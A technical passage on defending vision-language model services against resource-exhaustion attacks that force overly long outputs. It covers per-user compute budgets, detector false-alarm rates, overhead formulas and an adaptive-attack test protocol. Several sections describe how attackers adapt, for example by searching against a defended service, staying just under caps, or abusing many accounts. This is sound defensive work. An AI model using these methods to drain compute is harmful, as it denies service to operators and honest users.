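Most published results are average reductions in length or latency. An operator can't work out from an average how much capacity to keep in reserve, because an attacker can keep repeating the inputs that require the most computation. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* distinguishes hard caps, which limit computation, from routing and statistical stopping, which reduce the expected computation without limiting the worst case.

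The limit should apply to a user over a period, since a cap on each answer doesn't restrict how many answers the user requests. Suppose a server accepts a request whenever the user has some allowance left, deducts GPU time as it generates the answer, and lets running answers finish. Over T minutes, one account can use at most:

stored allowance + refill per minute × T + simultaneous requests × cost of a full-length answer

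In an example with invented numbers, an account can store up to 20 seconds of GPU time, regains 20 seconds a minute, and runs one request at a time, with a full-length answer taking 30 seconds. Over ten minutes, the account can use at most 20 + 200 + 30 = 250 seconds of GPU time. A limit of five requests a minute would allow 1,500 seconds.

A provider can test this limit without an attack image by simulating a perfect attack. On a test server, it can block the EOS token, so that every answer runs to the output cap, and then send requests from one account as fast as the rules allow. The stated limit is wrong if the measured GPU time exceeds it.

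The total also depends on how many accounts an attacker can open. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* describes Bounded Escalation, a defence against GateDrain for services that pass images from a device to the cloud. Separate budgets for each sender did not limit the total load from a flood of false identities, but a shared limit on all unauthenticated senders did. The shared limit cut the 99th-percentile latency of legitimate requests from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds, but it also raised the share of legitimate unauthenticated requests that the service rejected from 2.8 to 52.1 per cent. Anyone who states a limit should therefore also report the cost of opening another account and how many honest users the limit turns away.

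### Honest answers, including long ones

A defence can reduce the computation that attacks cause by making every answer shorter. To detect this, a tester should run the same clean requests with and without the defence and report how many answers change, how many end early and how many requests fail. The tester should also check the quality of the changed answers, and could use the judge model that Ni and colleagues used to score answers produced under attack, since they told it not to reward length. People should check a sample of the scores, especially where a small error matters, as in a number copied from an invoice.

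Evaluations should report results for long answers separately, because a test of VLMs that uses only short captions would make a tight output cap look harmless. The same problem can occur in object detection. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* describes an evaluation in which a cap of ten objects per image kept the number of detected objects close to normal under attack. The evaluators had chosen ten to match the largest number of objects in any of their images, but the same cap would discard real objects in a crowded street.

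The harm to honest users also depends on the defence's threshold. TrackShield protects software that follows objects through video, partly by removing tracks that look false. It lowered a standard accuracy score by 0.97 points at a cautious setting, but from 57.19 to 14.70 at the most aggressive one. A result at one threshold would hide this difference, so a tester should report both the extra computation an attack causes and the harm to honest users across a range of settings.

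### Every kind of excessive answer

The tests should include repetitive loops, hidden special tokens, long coherent text and prolonged reasoning. The most useful summary is the worst result among the four. A defence that removed 90 per cent of the extra computation caused by loops and none of that caused by the other three would average 22.5 per cent, but it would give no protection against an attacker who avoided loops.

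The tester has to count every token the model generates, including those it doesn't display. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* recommends protecting intermediate reasoning, calls to outside tools and multi-turn conversations as well as the final output. A VLM that can zoom into an image or run a search might give a short answer after many computationally intensive steps, so limiting only the answer's length would leave most of the computation unrestricted.

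### Overhead and access

A defence that runs on every request saves computation only if:

attack share × fraction of the extra cost removed × extra cost of an attack > overhead per request

The overhead includes any increase in the length of answers to clean requests. WildGuard, the safety filter that Ni and colleagues tested, fails this test against JPPO, an attack it was not built to stop. On Qwen2.5-VL, it added about 1.1 seconds to each clean request but rejected so few JPPO prompts that it saved only about 0.27 seconds per attacked request. If the added delay is mostly GPU time, the filter would use more GPU time than it saved even if every request were an attack.

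TrackShield did much better, adding at most 1.2 milliseconds per video frame and cutting tracking time under attack from 139.9 to 6.27 milliseconds. By the same formula, it saves time once attacks make up about 0.9 per cent of frames. However, it protects only one stage. In another test, a step that ran before TrackShield's limits took effect accounted for 10.85 of the 10.94 seconds of tracking time under attack. Tests should therefore measure overhead and savings across the whole request.

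To check what access a defence needs, the tester can list every signal it reads and every setting it changes, then run it with nothing else available. For an integrator, this means testing through the live interface, which may hide the model's reasoning or ignore a requested setting.

### Attackers who know the defence

A test on existing attack images measures only whether the defence disrupts those images. An attacker who knows about the defence, or can see its effects, will build different ones. Tests against such adaptive attacks matter most, because a defence that fails them protects the operator only until attackers adjust.

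Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) that many defences for image classifiers had made the usual attack calculations fail without making the classifier robust. Some added a step, such as rounding, that kept an attacker from calculating a useful gradient. Others changed the image at random, so that each calculation gave a different result. Both kinds looked strong until the researchers optimised the attack through the defence, either by replacing the added step with a smooth approximation or by averaging over many random changes.

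An adaptive attack can still be too weak to test a defence properly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr and colleagues broke defences whose developers had already tried to test them adaptively. They concluded that no standard attack suits every defence, so testers have to work out what each defence relies on and attack that. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found the same weakness in language models' defences against jailbreaks and hidden instructions. These defences had performed well on fixed sets of attacks but failed against attackers who adapted to them.

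Like the early classifier defences, the image filters tested on VLMs round values, as JPEG compression and quantisation do, or introduce randomness, as random resizing does. Several of these filters were among the twelve simple defences that failed once researchers adapted GateDrain to them.

The VLM tests don't show whether the same would happen with VLMs. *ChronoPatch* tested the repetition penalty and early stopping on fixed attack images. Ni and colleagues also replayed prebuilt images and prompts in their server tests, and they describe no attempt to rebuild their attacks against the filters. Replaying the same inputs is a good way to compare controls under identical conditions, but it gives little evidence of how long the protection would last.

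An attacker who sees only the model's responses can adapt to a defence without special knowledge, by searching against the defended service and keeping whichever images still work. Testing with an attack developed against the undefended service is therefore less realistic. The defence may still make the search longer, so the number of extra queries is worth measuring.

The search can also target a particular answer length. ChronoPatch's second stage already does this, using a threshold based on 1.3 or 2 times the clean length, depending on the model. An attacker who suspected an alarm at three times the normal length could search for answers just below that length.

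Hard caps hold even when the attacker knows about them, but *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* warns that an attacker can stay just under each of several caps and still overload the whole system.

An attacker may also try to trigger the defence deliberately. The same survey describes systems that check whether a prediction is reliable and refuse to answer if it isn't. Someone who can trigger the refusal can deny service to others. A VLM service could have the same problem if it suspended an integrator's whole account because of one customer's hostile images.

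### How often an alarm is right

Suppose one request in 1,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 90 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of legitimate requests. Out of 100,000 requests, 100 are attacks and the detector catches 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 legitimate requests. Only 90 of its 1,089 alarms, or about 8 per cent, are for actual attacks.

| Attack share | Attacks caught per 100,000 requests | Honest requests flagged | Alarms that are right |
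|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 0.5% | 450 | 995 | 31% |
| 5% | 4,500 | 950 | 83% |

At an attack share of 0.1 per cent, cutting off every flagged answer would do more harm than good in many services. *ChronoPatch* reports that Qwen3-VL's answers average about 403 tokens when clean and 938 when attacked. At those lengths, stopping 90 attacks at the normal length would save about 48,000 tokens, or 0.12 per cent of all the tokens the service generates, but 999 honest users could lose the end of their answers.

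A detector that looks for long or repetitive text will mostly wrongly flag honest users who need such text, such as someone transcribing a price list. If their requests make up 5 per cent of honest traffic and receive all the false alarms, a detector with a 1 per cent false-positive rate flags one in five of them.

If 0.1 per cent of requests are attacks, the detector can flag no more than about 0.09 per cent of legitimate requests for at least half of its alarms to be correct. Waiting for a second alarm from the same user helps in theory. If one user in 1,000 is an attacker, each user sends two requests and errors are independent, 89 per cent of users with two alarms are attackers. But errors are unlikely to be independent, because someone who uploads one price list will probably upload another.

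The response should therefore match the strength of the evidence. If an answer has repeated in an exact loop for hundreds of tokens, the service can reasonably end it, since the user loses little even if the alarm is false. If an answer is long but coherent, the service could pause and offer to continue. This would briefly delay an honest user, but an attacker would have to send another request and use more of their allowance. To continue, the server would need only another prefill, or less if it kept the cache.

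Slowing a user down also does less harm than cutting an answer off, but the server should delay the user's next request, because slowing a running answer may keep its cache in memory for longer and so delay other people. Charging for tokens avoids the need for a detector. Honest users pay for the long answers they wanted, and the attacker's allowance runs out. Charging is unfair only when someone else made the answer long, for example when an honest user uploads a hostile image they found online.

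Alarms are more often correct during a large attack. The last two rows of the table are close to the attack shares that overloaded BLIP-2 and Qwen2.5-VL on a server that was already 80 per cent busy. A provider could respond more firmly when the queue grows, but it should first check that the growth doesn't come from a rush of honest users. In that case, the share of correct alarms would be as low as before.

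### A test protocol

A defence should be tested on models that fail in different ways. Under ChronoPatch, InternVL3 mostly repeats itself and LLaVA hardly does, so a test needs at least one model of each kind, plus one that reasons before answering. Each should run with the output cap, decoding settings and serving software that an operator would use. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* makes a similar recommendation for object detectors, where an attack measured without the usual limits can look stronger than it is in practice.

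The attacks should cover all four levels of access, first in their published form and then adapted to the defence:

| Access | Published attacks to start from | Adapted version |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Verbose Images, LingoLoop, JPPO | Optimise through the defence, or through a close approximation of it |
| Logit-access | VLMInferSlow | Search using the defended model's answers and probabilities |
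| Response-only | ChronoPatch | Search using the defended model's answers alone |
| Transfer | JPPO, built on another model | Put a copy of the defence on that other model while building the input |

Testing with Hidden Tail and with readable text in the scene would also cover hidden tokens and prolonged reasoning. The people who build the adapted attacks should have the defence's code and thresholds, and ideally should not be its developers. They should increase the attack's budget until the attack stops getting stronger. When Ni and colleagues doubled the number of steps in JPPO against undefended BLIP-2, estimated energy use rose by another 11 to 12 per cent, so their standard setting had not quite reached that point.

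An attack that keeps the best of many attempts will also keep some that scored well by chance. To account for this, Ni and colleagues selected the strongest input during construction and then measured it again. A defence test needs the same second measurement, repeated several times. It should also repeat the undefended attack to show how much the results vary by chance.

Adapted attacks take more computing time than reused images, but a small test is feasible. At the speed measured for JPPO, building inputs for five models from 100 pictures would take about 420 GPU hours, or a little over two days on eight GPUs. Running the defence at every step would add to this time.

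The clean requests should include short captions, full transcriptions of documents, tables with repeated values, detailed descriptions for blind users, and hard questions that require long reasoning. Testing stateful detection also requires series of similar photographs and video frames. The set must also be large, because if n clean requests produce no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. A hundred requests without a false alarm can therefore rule out only rates above 3 per cent, and it takes about 3,000 to rule out rates above 0.1 per cent.

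The last part of the test should run on a shared server. Ni and colleagues provide a useful model. They replayed the same arrival times, users, inputs and random seeds under each control, for three arrival patterns. Each time, they discarded the first 500 requests and measured the next 5,000. A new test should add continuous batching and realistic memory limits, which their experiment left out, and raise the attack share until the server can't keep up. For honest users, it should measure the wait for the first token, the times within which 95 and 99 per cent of requests finish, and the number of useful answers completed per minute.

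Tests should count completed answers because a defence can replace one kind of damage with another. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* reports that three common controls (batching, limited buffers and confidence thresholds) did not stop AESOP, an attack on a chain of several models. Instead, they changed its effect to a collapse in throughput or lost data. Measuring only the latency of successful requests could miss both. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* likewise recommends measuring model behaviour, hardware load and the effect on the service together.

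### How the existing defences compare

"Untested" in the table marks a requirement for which none of the studies described above gives a result on a VLM.

| Defence | Limits cost per user? | Honest answers | Coverage | Adaptive attacks | Overhead | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image filters | No | Length changes on some models; correctness untested | Partial for loops and coherent text; hidden tokens and reasoning untested | Untested; similar filters failed in another system | Probably low; untested | Both |
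| Prompt sanitisation | No | Untested | Small, uncertain effect; hidden tokens and reasoning untested | Untested | Probably low; untested | Both |
| Diffusion purification | No | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Both, with enough hardware |
| Retraining the encoder or language model | No | Untested | Untested | Untested | Little per request; high training cost | Provider |
| Output cap | Only with a limit on requests | Cuts off long answers; how many is untested | All, if it counts every token | Limit holds by design | Negligible | Both, where the interface allows |
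| Repetition penalty | No | Changes many answers; quality untested | Tested on loops; others untested | Untested | Probably low; untested | Provider; integrator if offered |
| Early stopping for repetition | No | Untested | Some loops; weak on coherent text; hidden tokens and reasoning untested | Untested | Probably low; untested | Provider; integrator for streamed text |
| Stateful detection | No | Untested | Any symptom, but only during a search | Untested; failed on classifiers | Low on classifiers; untested on VLMs | Both |
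| Withholding token probabilities | No | Text unchanged; users lose confidence scores | Only attacks that use probabilities | Weakened an attack that then relied on length | None | Provider |
| Request limits | No, because requests differ in cost | Effect on heavy users untested | All | Evenly spaced requests pass | Negligible | Both |
| Compute budgets and fair scheduling | Budgets do, for each account; scheduling shares capacity | Untested | All, if they count every token | Untested; extra accounts weaken them | Probably low; untested | Both, each for its own users |
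| Reusing answers to exact copies | No | Little change expected; untested | Any repeated input | One changed pixel avoids it | Probably low; untested | Both |

The defences that limit resource use work without recognising an attack, while those that try to recognise or remove one have not been shown to resist an attacker who adapts. This favours building a defence on limits and using filters and detectors to reduce the damage that remains. The two designs below are inferences from the separate results. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* found no defence shown to contain an attack across a whole system, so both designs would need testing under the full protocol before an operator relied on them.

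### A layered design for a provider

The first layer would be a limit on each user's GPU time, or on their tokens weighted by the compute each takes. It would count visual tokens, special tokens and hidden reasoning. The provider could base the limit on its spare capacity. The four-GPU server in the earlier example had 48 seconds of GPU time to spare each minute. If each new account were limited to 5 seconds a minute, slightly more than one ordinary Qwen2.5-VL answer takes, an attacker would need about ten accounts to use up the spare capacity. Established customers could have a higher limit.

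The defence should next limit the number and size of images, the output length and the cache memory for each request. The output cap should depend on the task, with an option to continue when a legitimate answer reaches it. A fair scheduler and continuous batching would then reduce how long other users wait.

Detection would supplement these limits. A monitor of the raw tokens could stop generation when it finds an exact loop or a long run of special tokens. Weaker signs, such as redundant text or a series of similar images with increasingly long answers, would lead to a pause, a lower cap or a lower priority for the user's next request. The provider would add an image filter or a retrained encoder only if it reduced the effect of adaptive attacks on its own model without harming answers to clean inputs.

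The layers also need testing together because one can interfere with another. Early stopping, for example, can hide the rising answer lengths that a stateful detector looks for. Switching off one layer at a time, and rebuilding the attack each time, would show which layers strengthen the defence and which only add delay.

### A layered design for an integrator

An integrator should first give customers as little control over the request as the product allows. For a shop's photo assistant, the integrator can write the prompt, accept one image at a time and shrink it to the smallest size at which the product still works. This removes the prompt half of JPPO and limits the compute used for prefill.

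The integrator can then set an output cap from its own records of normal answers. In the earlier example of Qwen2.5-VL with a fixed prompt, a cap near 110 words limited an attack to about 1.4 times the normal length. If the integrator hosted the model itself on a server that was 80 per cent busy, and latency rose by the same factor, attacks would overload the server once they made up about 15 per cent of requests. Additional ordinary requests would overload it at 20 per cent, so altering the image would gain the attacker very little.

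Each customer also needs a token budget and a fair place in the integrator's own queue. Visitors without accounts could share a separate budget, so an attack on it wouldn't stop service for registered customers. The integrator should investigate any large gap between billed tokens and the length of the visible text, after allowing for reasoning that the service normally hides.

If the service streams its answers, the integrator can also close the connection when an answer is clearly looping. Before relying on this, the integrator should cut off a few long answers early and check that doing so lowers the bill.
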